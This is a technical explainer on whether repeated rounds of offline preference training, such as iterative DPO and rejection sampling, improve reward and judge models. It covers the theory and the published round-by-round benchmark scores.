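# Is Repeated Offline Preference Training Worth It for Reward and Judge Models?

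## Reward models, judge models and the repeated training loop

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which is higher for better answers. A judge model is a language model that reads one or more answers, usually writes some reasoning, and then gives a verdict in words, such as "B is better". Developers use both to score the output of other AI systems because people cannot grade millions of answers.

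Developers train many reward and judge models in a loop. The current model writes judgments on examples where the developer already knows which answer is better. A filter keeps the correct judgments, and the developer trains on them to produce an updated model, which starts the next cycle. One pass through the cycle is a round, though many papers call it an iteration. Each further round takes more computing time and engineering work, and its benefit depends on details of the loop that vary a good deal between recipes.

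### Scores and verdicts

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is used to train ChatGPT and similar assistants. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts a language model, called the policy, so that the reward model scores its answers highly. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) lists other uses, including filtering training data and picking the best of several candidate answers. Judge models have the same uses and also grade finished systems. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) notes that many popular leaderboards rely on one fixed judge, at that time often GPT-4.

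Building a reward model usually starts from an existing language model. As Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, describe it, the developer adds or swaps in a final layer that outputs a single number, then trains the result on triples of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

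$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ and $b$ are two answers, $r(x,a)$ is the score of answer $a$, and $P(a \succ b \mid x)$ is the probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three points gives about 0.95. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one.

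Only differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to the same prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, so a score of 4.5 has no meaning by itself. The differences can be very small. In an example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. A longer version of the wrong sentence got 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores give the correct sentence about a 50% chance of beating the short wrong one, and the long wrong one about a 54% chance of beating the correct one.

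A judge model generates text as an ordinary language model does, writing out its reasoning and verdict, which together form the judgment trace. Generating the trace takes extra computation on every comparison, but it lets a person read the reasons for the verdict. The gain in accuracy is less clear. In *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a judge and a reward model from the same 7-billion-parameter language model on the same human preferences. The judge was right on 72.4% of text-creation pairs, against 69.4% for the reward model, but the two were almost level on mathematics, at 85.0% and 84.8%. Ye and colleagues also argue that having to produce reasons makes a judge less likely to learn accidental patterns in the data, such as a preference for long answers.

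When a judge reads two answers side by side, its verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Careful testers therefore present each pair in both orders. Consistent accuracy is the share of pairs that the judge gets right both times.

Reward models and judge models overlap. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) treat a judge as a generative reward model, because its preferences can be used in RLHF just as numerical scores can. They expect the two lines of research to merge.

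### The DPO loss

Since a judge produces text, training it means making good traces more probable. Supervised training does this directly: it takes correct traces and raises their probability, word by word. The main alternative is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed as a simpler substitute for the reinforcement learning step of RLHF. DPO needs pairs, one output to move towards and one to move away from. For a single pair the loss is

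$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

and training minimises its average over all pairs. The symbols, read for a judge, are these:

- $x$ is the whole input: the instructions to the judge, the user's question and both answers.
- $y_w$ is the chosen trace and $y_l$ the rejected trace.
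- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to the trace $y$.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the model as it stood when training began.
- $\beta$ is a positive constant that controls how closely the trained model stays to the reference.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry formula.

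This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with the score $r$ replaced by $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. A trace scores high if training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model. At the first step the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Each update then raises the probability of the chosen trace and lowers that of the rejected one, weighting most heavily the pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

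Because the loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected outputs, it can fall even while the chosen output becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one drops faster. Pang, Yuan and colleagues saw this in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* when they trained a policy (not a judge) on grade-school mathematics problems. They added a supervised term that holds up the probability of the chosen solution. After one round, accuracy was 73.1% with the term and 61.8% without it, a larger difference than any of their later rounds produced. Ye and colleagues mix a very small supervised term into their judge training for a similar reason.

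The DPO formula does not depend on where the pairs came from or when they were generated. Training can therefore be offline, meaning that a developer generates all the pairs beforehand and keeps the dataset fixed while the weights change.

### One round on one example

*Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a useful example. A user supplies a short text about a French pub called The Phoenix, with its location, price level and customer rating, and asks for only the name and type of place. Answer A gives both but adds the location and price range. Answer B gives only the name and type. B is labeled better because the user asked for nothing more. The counts in the steps below are invented.

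1. *Sampling.* The current model receives the question and both answers and writes eight traces. In the first round the current model is the seed model, typically an ordinary instruction-following language model. Random sampling makes the traces differ. One checks each answer against the request, notices the extra attributes in A and settles on B. Another treats the extra detail as a merit and settles on A.
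2. *Filtering.* A script compares each verdict with the label. Five traces say B and pass, three say A and fail. Keeping only outputs that pass such a check is called rejection sampling.
3. *Building the training data.* For supervised training, the script picks one of the five correct traces and throws the rest away. For DPO it matches correct traces with incorrect ones, so that a trace ending in B becomes $y_w$ and a trace ending in A becomes $y_l$.
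4. *Updating.* The developer repeats these steps over thousands of questions and then trains the model on the result.

Actual training recipes draw more samples. Saha and colleagues have the model write five evaluation plans per question and carry out each plan eight times, four times in each order of the answers, producing forty traces per question.

The filter checks only the verdict. In the trace that Saha and colleagues print, the model makes the debatable complaint that both answers say "pub" instead of "French pub", but the trace passes because the model then correctly picks B. With only two possible verdicts, random guessing would also get half the traces through. A mathematics problem with a numerical answer provides a much stricter filter, because a wrong derivation seldom produces the right number.

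### What a second round changes

The second round repeats every step above. What changes is the model that writes the traces, and through it the training data.

Suppose the updated model now says B in seven traces out of eight. For supervised training, this question yields much the same material as before. The new material comes from hard questions, where the seed model never found the right verdict but the updated model sometimes does. Wang and colleagues draw 15 judgments per example and drop the example if none is right, and they expect the training set to grow in this way from round to round. Under DPO, the training set can also shrink, because a question that the model now gets right in all eight traces has no incorrect trace to pair and drops out.

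Developers have workarounds for the shortage of mistakes. When training a policy, Pang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature (the setting that controls randomness) from 0.8 to 1.3 for the third and fourth rounds to try to get enough wrong solutions. Ye and colleagues prompt the model twice, once with a true hint about which answer is better and once with a false one, to get both a correct and an incorrect judgment for any question.

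If the second round reuses the first round's questions, it adds new traces that lead to the same labels, but no new outside information about which answers are better.

### Choices inside the loop

Recipes that all go by the name "iterative" differ in at least four ways.

Supervised training uses a simpler loss than DPO, but it raises the probability of any wording that correct and incorrect traces share, and they share most of it. Ye and colleagues point out that "answer 1 has logical errors, so 2 is better" and the same sentence with the numbers swapped are each correct somewhere in the data, so a model can learn the phrasing without learning when to apply it. Their judge did better with DPO than with supervised training alone on every dataset they tried. Pang and colleagues measured this effect in policy training and found that supervised training on correct solutions alone raised the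 probability of incorrect ones almost as much.

The methods also differ in which model each round starts from. Wang and colleagues train the seed model again each round on the newest traces, so earlier rounds influence the final model only through the data they helped to produce. Saha and colleagues continue from the latest model, so weight changes from earlier rounds carry over. Continuing with DPO also requires choosing a reference model. Pang and colleagues reset it to the latest model at each round, so $\beta$ limits the drift within a round but not the total drift from the seed model.

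How to interpret the results depends heavily on whether each round reuses prompts or takes fresh ones. Saha and colleagues use 5,000 questions for the first DPO round and the remaining 16,700 or so for the second. A second round like this adds new labelled examples as well as a new sampler, so either could explain a rise in the score.

Labels come from several sources. Ye and colleagues had one person annotate each pair and another check it. Wang and colleagues construct their labels without annotators. A language model answers the real question, then writes an altered version of the question and answers that too. The second answer counts as the worse reply to the original question. Answer A in the pub example, for instance, would be a fine reply to a question asking for four attributes. For mathematics, a reference answer determines which solution is correct. The model in training can also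 supply the label. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys methods that take a majority vote over several judgments, or that have a model grade judgments as well as answers. With a majority vote, the filter only checks that the model agrees with itself, so a mistake that most traces share is accepted as correct.

| Recipe | Model in training | Loss | Each new round starts from | Prompts in later rounds | Labels |
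|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Judge | Supervised, one correct trace per example | Seed model | Same pool | Construction |
| Saha and colleagues | Judge | Supervised, then DPO | Last model | Fresh | Construction; reference answers for mathematics |
| Ye and colleagues | Judge | DPO with a small supervised term | Single round | None | People |
| Pang and colleagues | Policy | DPO with a supervised term | Last model | Same set | Reference answers |

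### From offline to online

Training in rounds is better seen as one region of a continuous scale than as a distinct method. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines this scale by $s$, the number of weight updates between refreshes of the sampling model. In offline training, all samples come from the starting model, so $s$ is infinite. In online training, $s$ is 1, so every update uses samples from the newest weights. Settings in between are semi-online, and the paper tests values of 5, 10 and 100.

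The recipes above are near the offline end of the scale. Saha and colleagues train for at most 1,000 updates per round, and Pang and colleagues for at most 5,000. A loop that restarts from the seed model is harder to place on that scale, because each round uses samples from a newer model but resets the weights to those of the seed model.

With a large $s$, the sampling model stays fixed for longer between refreshes, so a developer can generate traces on many machines at once without waiting for the trainer. Online reinforcement learning largely loses this advantage. Its most common algorithm in this literature is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Lanchantin and colleagues ran all their comparisons on a policy, so their results apply to judges only by analogy.

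### Two loops that share a name

"Iterative training" can mean retraining the judge on its own filtered judgments, or retraining a policy over repeated rounds on scores from a judge or reward model. In the policy loop, the judge may never change. The two are easy to confuse, especially because some systems do both with the same model. Silva and colleagues remark that most self-improvement schemes built around judges improve the answers and leave the judge unchanged.

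The most direct evidence on whether extra rounds are worth it for reward and judge models comes from repeatedly training judges. Evidence from policy training is more plentiful and often better controlled, and it is relevant because the losses and sampling are the same. But a policy has to produce a good answer, while a judge has to choose between two, so only the judge has a coin-toss chance of passing the filter by guessing.

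### Where the loop came from

The loop began in policy training. STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022) had a language model write out solutions to problems, kept those that reached the right answer, trained the model on them with supervised training, and repeated the process. ReST-EM, a later form of ReST, also repeated supervised training on a model's own filtered solutions. From 2023, iterative DPO used rejected outputs as well, and Self-Rewarding Language Models (2024) had the policy judge its own outputs and write new prompts for every round. Pang and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024) applied iterative DPO to reasoning problems with known answers. Their policy, Llama-2-70B-Chat, is long obsolete, but the way its gains shrank each round is still instructive. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 55.6% to 73.1%, 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% over four rounds on a fixed set of prompts. By 2025,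 online training with GRPO had become widespread for reasoning models and was a serious alternative to repeated offline rounds.

### The benchmarks

Five test sets supply most of the published scores for reward and judge models.

- *RewardBench* holds 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The score is accuracy, and guessing gives 50%.
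- *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six domains, most of them with one right answer among four, so guessing gives 25%. Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original.
- *JudgeBench* consists of 350 pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, each with one objectively correct and one subtly wrong answer from the same model. Tan and colleagues test both orders and count contradictory verdicts as errors.
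- *PPE* (Preference Proxy Evaluations) comes from Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. It combines 16,038 human votes between pairs of answers with 2,555 prompts that have 32 machine-checkable answers each. Its makers compared the scores with how people rated policies after RLHF.
- *RM-Bench* pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones and writes each in three styles, from terse to heavily formatted. Its "hard" accuracy covers the cases where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. One leading reward model of 2024 managed 46.6% under that condition, below chance.

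*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses both versions of RewardBench, and *AdaJudge* (2026) uses RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Neither uses PPE. Scores reported under the same benchmark name do not always cover the same questions. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* leaves out one of the six RewardBench 2 domains and reserves 500 of the remaining 1,763 cases for developing its method, so its scores cannot be compared directly with those on the public leaderboard.

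## What theory says a further round can add

A second round can change up to four things at once. It brings new samples from the updated model and may bring new prompts. It also adds optimization steps, often with the DPO reference model reset to the latest weights, and produces new checkpoints (saved copies of the model), from which the developer picks the one that does best on held-out examples. Only the new samples require a second round. A developer could make similar changes to the rest in a single round by including every prompt, training for longer, loosening the constraint that keeps the model close to the reference model, and saving more checkpoints.

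Published recipes combine these changes in different ways. Saha and colleagues make all four in their second DPO round. They save a checkpoint every 100 steps and choose one using 300 held-out examples, and they sample new traces because they assume the earlier model's are of lower quality. Wang and colleagues restart from the seed model each round, so their optimization steps don't accumulate. But their first round used judgments from Mixtral and later rounds used judgments from the Llama model being trained, so the second round also changed which model family produced the traces.

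### The coverage argument

The usual argument for sampling again is that training changes what the model writes, so the updated model makes some mistakes that the seed model's traces don't contain, and more training on those traces can't correct them. Reinforcement learning theory treats this as a problem of coverage, meaning how well a dataset represents the outputs that a trained model might produce.

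Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, make this precise for policies. Suppose the offline answers come from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Global coverage means that some constant $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ satisfies

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\le C_{\mathrm{glo}}\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

A large constant means some policy could favor an answer that the reference model almost never writes. Song and colleagues rate a policy by its expected true reward minus a penalty for its KL divergence from the reference model, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If DPO has learned the true reward with mean squared error $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's own answers, its policy falls short of the best policy by at most order $C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

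Without global coverage, the guarantee no longer holds. The counterexample has three possible answers. The reference model produces only the first two, and the data contain nothing about the third. DPO can fit the data almost perfectly while making the first two answers slightly less probable than they should be. The missing probability goes to the third answer, and the KL penalty is infinite because the reference model gives that answer zero probability.

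Online reinforcement learning needs a weaker coverage condition. Song and colleagues prove a bound of the same form, but its constant depends only on policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference model. This constant is never larger than $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ and may be much smaller, though it can still be exponentially large. The proof assumes that the reward model's scores are bounded, which keeps the trained policy within that divergence.

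The fresh samples in this theorem carry no new human labels, because the reward model learns from the same offline dataset that DPO uses. They help because they can be used to measure how far the policy has drifted on its own outputs. Song and colleagues used this idea in HyPO, a method that adds a drift penalty, computed on fresh, unlabeled samples, to the DPO loss. On a summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, as judged by GPT-4, against 44.4% for DPO. It also drifted less, with a KL divergence of 49 against 69. So some of the benefit of new samples may not require a full round of filtering and pairing.

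Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, analyze rounds directly. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and answer. For a fixed dataset, with a learner that deliberately scores uncertain answers low, they bound the shortfall of the learned policy $\hat\pi$ against any other policy $\pi$:

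$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le 2c\,\big\lVert \mathbb{E}_x[\phi(x,\pi)]-\nu\big\rVert_{\Sigma_{\mathrm{off}}^{-1}}$$

Here $J$ is the true reward minus the KL penalty, $\phi(x,\pi)$ is the average feature vector of $\pi$'s answers, $\nu$ is a fixed reference vector, and $c$ grows with $d$. The matrix $\Sigma_{\mathrm{off}}$ summarizes which feature differences the dataset contains. The norm is large when $\pi$'s answers differ from the reference in directions that few comparisons cover.

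Their iterative algorithm does not need coverage. In each round, one model writes the best answers it can, a second writes answers whose reward is most uncertain, and people compare them. The result comes within $\epsilon$ of the optimum after roughly $d^2/(\gamma^2\epsilon^2)$ comparisons, where $d$ is the number of features the reward depends on and $\gamma$ depends on how large the rewards can get. The number of rounds in the proof grows slightly faster than $d$. A neural reward model can have thousands of features in its last layer, so this worst-case guarantee is of little help to a developer deciding between one round and two.

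It also relies on new human preferences in every round. Xiong and colleagues call a method offline if a fixed reward model labels the fresh samples, no matter how often the policy changes.

### When fresh samples should make no difference

In apparent contrast, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that learning a reward model and optimizing against it online gives the same policy as fitting the policy offline, if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same reward functions and optimization is exact. This holds regardless of coverage or the amount of data. If the loss includes a reference model, the policy class must also contain the optimal policy.

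The two sets of theorems are compatible because they assume different things. Song and colleagues let the learner fit the data approximately and ask how badly it might behave elsewhere. Swamy and colleagues assume that both routes find their exact optimum. They also give an information-theoretic reason to expect no advantage: a reward model's labels for fresh samples cannot contain more information about human preferences than the dataset it was trained on.

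Their own experiments nevertheless favored fresh samples. They trained Pythia models to summarize posts, using DPO both online and offline to keep the optimizer the same. After an offline DPO run, they drew 25 summaries per prompt from the trained policy, had a reward model trained on the original preference data pick the best and worst, and ran DPO again. This second pass beat a second pass over the old pairs with the same number of updates. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the online pass barely changed the win rate. In this setting, the new samples and their reward-model labels mattered much more than extra steps or prompts.

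Swamy and colleagues doubt that coverage is the whole explanation, partly because the gap remained when the online and offline runs used the same regularizer. They propose that a reward model is easier to learn from limited data than a policy, since checking an answer is often simpler than writing one. Online training then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Two experiments fit this account. When summaries were two words long, which makes writing about as easy as checking, online training's advantage shrank to about one percentage point. The advantage disappeared when the reward was ROUGE-L, a score for word overlap with a reference summary, though another pass over the offline data still helped slightly.

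### Where a judge differs from a policy

None of these theorems was written with judges in mind, and the coverage argument transfers only in part.

Verdicts are easy to cover because if a judge picks the correct answer 10% of the time, no other judge can pick it more than ten times as often. But a 300-word trace in which each word has an average probability of one half has a total probability of about $2^{-300}$, so the global coverage constant for traces is at least $10^{90}$. A fixed dataset can show both verdicts on every pair but only a vanishing fraction of the reasoning that might lead to them. New samples are useful to the extent that the verdict depends on details of that reasoning.

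The argument hardly applies to recipes that restart from the seed model. Wang and colleagues train the seed model on traces from its successor, so the model that learns from the fresh samples did not generate them. Their supervised loss also uses only traces with correct verdicts, so the new model's mistakes never enter the training set. Such a recipe needs a different justification, namely that a better judge writes better traces to imitate.

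A judge's inputs may also stay the same, because updating the judge does not change the questions and answer pairs in its training set. An updated policy, by contrast, writes new answers, which a reward model trained on old answers may misjudge. Sampling new traces from the judge does not prepare it for answers from newer policies unless the developer also collects new pairs.

A label on a judge's input can also be reused to check the verdicts of any number of traces, whereas a human preference between two policy answers applies only to those two answers. The check is exact if the label is right, and it doesn't rely on a reward model that may be flawed. But a stored label doesn't generalize to new pairs as a reward model does, so relying on labels removes the mechanism that Swamy and colleagues propose. Filtering traces by label is closer to their ROUGE-L experiment, where checking an answer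 amounts to looking up a reference, which suggests that fresh traces would add little. The analogy is loose, though, because a judge still has to learn reasoning that works on pairs whose labels it has never seen.

The verdict filter's preferences also don't fit the assumption by Xiong and colleagues that true rewards lie between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the largest gap this allows, 1, gives a preference probability of only 0.73. The filter prefers a correct trace to an incorrect one every time, which corresponds to an infinite gap. DPO can therefore keep lowering its loss on such pairs by widening the implicit reward gap between the two traces, and the result depends on when the developer stops training. Part of the gain from a second round could come from extra training steps and a better-chosen stopping point.

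### The argument for saturation

Filtering against fixed labels adds no new label information, though later rounds can make better use of what is already there. A two-way label carries at most one bit, so the labels on the 20,582 examples that Wang and colleagues selected contain at most about 2.6 kilobytes, however many rounds reuse them.

In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) describe how a model can improve without new information, a process they call sharpening. A model often recognizes a good answer more reliably than it produces one, so training can shift probability toward answers it already rates highly. Their main theoretical example uses the model's own probability of an answer as the rating. One algorithm samples many answers, keeps the highest-rated one and trains the model on it with supervised learning. Huang and colleagues prove that this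 works when the starting model gives good answers enough probability, a condition called coverage, and that in the worst case no method limited to a fixed number of samples per prompt does substantially better. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can avoid the coverage requirement.

Unlike their setting, a judge's filter uses outside labels, which add information the first time a developer uses them. Further rounds on the same pairs are close to sharpening, and a simple idealization shows how quickly the gains could run out.

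If supervised training reproduced the filtered traces perfectly, a second round on the same pairs would change nothing. After the first round, the model would write only the traces from the seed model that end in the correct verdict, in the same relative proportions. New samples would have the same mixture, and all of them would pass the filter. A second round can therefore improve results on those pairs only if the first round drew too few samples to find a correct trace on some pairs, the model fitted the traces imperfectly, or training on one pair improved its judgment on another.

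The corresponding ideal for KL-regularized training, the objective from which DPO derives, has a neat form. Let a correct verdict earn a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and let $p_0$ be the chance of a correct verdict before training. The optimal model after one round satisfies

$$\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

With $\beta=1$, a chance of 0.60 rises to 0.80. If the developer resets the reference model and repeats the round, it rises to 0.92. One round with $\beta=0.5$ also gives 0.92. In general, $T$ rounds with a reset reference have the same optimum as one round with $\beta$ divided by $T$. In this idealized setting, the second round has no effect if the reference stays at the seed model. Xiong and colleagues keep the original reference throughout because, with repeated resets, the reward comes to dominate the penalty.

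Reaching the same optimum in stages can still be easier. Xiong and colleagues give an example of rejection sampling in which the target distribution is so far from the starting model that only about one sample in 22,000 is accepted. Moving there in 11 steps raises acceptance to more than a third at each step. This is a good reason to iterate when correct outputs are rare, but a judge seldom has that problem, since even random guessing between two responses gives the correct verdict half the time. Correct verdicts are rare only on pairs where the judge is confidently wrong. If the judge has a 2% chance of a correct verdict on such a pair, 15 samples include at least one correct trace only 26% of the time. If the first round raises that chance to 10%, the figure becomes 79%. The larger training set that Wang and colleagues expect in later rounds would have to come from these pairs.

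### How many usable pairs are left

DPO has the opposite difficulty, because it needs a mistake as well as a success. Let a judge write $K$ traces for one input, each with chance $p$ of a correct verdict, and assume that the samples are independent. All are correct with probability $p^K$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the input yields at least one DPO pair with probability

$$1-p^K-(1-p)^K.$$

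| Traces per input ($K$) | $p=0.5$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.97$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.344 | 0.115 |
| 8 | 0.992 | 0.570 | 0.216 |
| 15 | 0.9999 | 0.794 | 0.367 |
| 30 | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.599 |

The top row matches one evaluation plan and one order of the answers in Saha and colleagues' recipe. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.97, the share of usable inputs falls from seven in eight to about one in nine. Drawing more samples raises this share but takes more compute. Saha and colleagues draw ten such groups of four per question, so if $p$ were 0.97 in every group, about 70% of questions would still give at least one pair.

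These figures are optimistic because $p$ varies from one input to another. The formula is concave in $p$, so this variation makes the average yield lower than the yield at the average $p$. In the extreme case, a judge that is always right on 90% of inputs and always wrong on the rest has an average $p$ of 0.9 but yields no pairs.

The judge's remaining disagreements with the constructed labels may also be less instructive. Some of these labels are wrong, and as the judge improves, label errors account for a larger share of the disagreements. When the label is wrong, DPO trains the judge to avoid its correct reasoning.

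Pang and colleagues had the same shortage of mistakes, yet found that two rounds of training beat a single round trained on twice as many pairs. However, they worked on mathematics problems, where the filter is stricter.

### A two-way verdict as a filter

A judge that guesses at random finds at least one correct verdict in 15 independent tries with probability $1-0.5^{15}$, or 0.99997. Wang and colleagues keep one correct trace per example, so they would keep almost every example even if the judge had guessed every verdict.

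Further rounds can raise the share of a judge's traces that reason soundly, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that sound traces always reach the correct verdict, while unsound ones reach it with probability $g$. Keeping only the traces with correct verdicts multiplies the odds of sound to unsound reasoning by $1/g$. For random guessing between two answers, $g$ is 0.5 and the odds double. If 60% of traces are sound at first, 75% of those kept are sound. If the trained model reproduces that mixture on fresh pairs, the next two rounds raise the share to 86% and then 92%. For a mathematics problem on which unsound reasoning succeeds 1% of the time, a single round raises the share from 60% to above 99%.

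This gives judges a reason to iterate that mathematics solvers mostly lack, but only if each round uses fresh pairs. On pairs the model has already trained on, it may have learned the correct letter along with the bad reasoning, in which case the filter removes nothing. A stricter filter could also achieve the same effect in one round. If a developer kept reasoning only when it led to the correct verdict in both orders of presentation, a random guesser would pass a quarter of the time, and the odds of sound reasoning against guessing would improve fourfold. Saha and colleagues sample both orders but check each trace separately.

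Shortcuts that correlate with the label are harder to filter out than guesses. If preferring the longer answer gives the correct verdict on 80% of the training pairs, each round improves the odds against that habit by a factor of only 1.25. If a shortcut works on every training pair, the factor is 1, and no number of rounds will remove it. The constructed pairs that Wang and colleagues use may allow a shortcut. The worse answer in each pair was written for an altered question, so a judge can often pick the better answer by checking which one fits the original wording, without learning to compare two answers that both address the original question.

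## Scores round by round in published judge training

If later rounds on the same pairs add little, a judge's scores should jump once and then level off. Wang and colleagues published enough scores to check this for Self-Taught Evaluators, a judge they trained at Meta in 2024. They ran five rounds with Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the seed model. That model is well out of date, but the scores are still useful because they cover three test sets.

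| Round | RewardBench | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | MT-Bench | HelpSteer2, average | HelpSteer2, consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 | 77.8 | 65.5 | 56.5 |
| 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 | 79.0 | 68.4 | 59.4 |
| 2 | 86.0 | 97.5 | 75.4 | 89.5 | 81.7 | 78.7 | 69.5 | 58.8 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 97.2 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 83.9 | 78.9 | 70.8 | 61.1 |
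| 4 | 87.7 | 98.0 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 82.2 | 77.5 | 71.4 | 61.9 |
| 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 | 78.9 | 71.0 | 60.6 |

The RewardBench column is the plain average of the four category columns that follow it. The MT-Bench column gives the judge's agreement with human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, excluding ties. The last two columns give average and consistent accuracy on the validation split of HelpSteer2, a dataset of human ratings.

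The first round added 8.5 of the 12.9 points gained on RewardBench, about two-thirds, and the later rounds added 2.1, 1.5, 0.2 and 0.6. (The seed model's category scores average about 76, not the reported 75.4, which would reduce the first-round gain to just under 8 points.) On MT-Bench, the first round added 1.2 points and no later round scored higher. GPT-4 scored 79.1 on the same votes, so there may have been little room left to improve. HelpSteer2 accuracy rose more gradually, with 2.9 of the 5.5 points coming in the first round and the peak in round four.

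### Which steps exceed the sampling error

A benchmark contains a limited number of questions, so a judge's score would shift somewhat on a different set of equally hard ones. For RewardBench, the size of this sampling error depends on the size of each category as well as the total, because a small category counts as much as a large one. Lambert and colleagues put 358 prompts in Chat, 456 in Chat Hard, 740 in Safety and 1,431 in Reasoning. If $p_c$ is the accuracy in category $c$ and $n_c$ the number of prompts, the standard error of the overall score is

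$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac14\sqrt{\sum_c\frac{p_c(1-p_c)}{n_c}}.$$

This comes to 0.61 points for the round-five judge. Weighting all 2,985 prompts equally gives 0.59, so averaging by category makes little difference.

A comparison between two rounds involves two such errors. If they were independent, the difference between the two scores would have a standard error of 0.9 to 1.0 points. The actual standard error is smaller because both judges answer the same prompts and fail on many of the same ones. For example, it would be about 0.45 points if exactly one of the two judges were right on 6% of the prompts. The second round's gain of 2.1 points exceeds the usual threshold of two standard errors in both cases. The third round's gain of 1.5 points exceeds it only with the smaller standard error, and the gains in rounds four and five don't exceed it in either case.

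The order of the answers also adds noise to the scores. Wang and colleagues retested the round-five judge with five random orderings and got scores from 88.3 to 88.9, a range as wide as the fifth round's gain. The judge scored 85.5 when the better answer always came first and 91.1 when it always came last. The 88.3 in the table is the average of those two scores.

More rounds did not reduce this sensitivity to order. The seed model contradicted itself on 18% of HelpSteer2 pairs when the answers were swapped, and the model trained for five rounds did so on 21%, even though Wang and colleagues considered position bias when choosing checkpoints. These shares are twice the gap between the two HelpSteer2 columns, because average accuracy counts a pair with contradictory verdicts as half right, while consistent accuracy counts it as wrong.

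### Where the later gains came from

The overall RewardBench score rose by 4.4 points between rounds one and five. Chat Hard added 3.8 points and Safety about 1.5, while Chat and Reasoning together subtracted 0.8.

The reasoning score peaked at 83.9 in round three and finished at 81.0, slightly below its level after round one. The drop from round one is within sampling error, but the lack of progress is odd because Wang and colleagues chose their training prompts from a category they call reasoning.

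Chat Hard scores may have kept rising because the test resembles the training data. It draws heavily on LLMBar, a test set in which many of the rejected answers respond to a similar but different instruction. The constructed training pairs contain similar rejected answers, so the later rounds may mainly have strengthened the shortcut of checking which answer fits the original wording. The flat MT-Bench scores are consistent with this explanation.

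### A different annotator in the first round

Mixtral wrote the traces for the first round only. To see how much this mattered, Wang and colleagues trained two more first-round judges on traces from the untrained Llama. The judge trained on Llama's judgments of pairs of Mixtral's answers scored 80.0, and the one trained on Llama's judgments of pairs of its own answers scored 81.4. The original first-round judge, for which Mixtral wrote both the answers and the judgments, scored 83.9. The choice of models therefore changed the first-round score by 2.5 to 3.9 points, more than the second round added.

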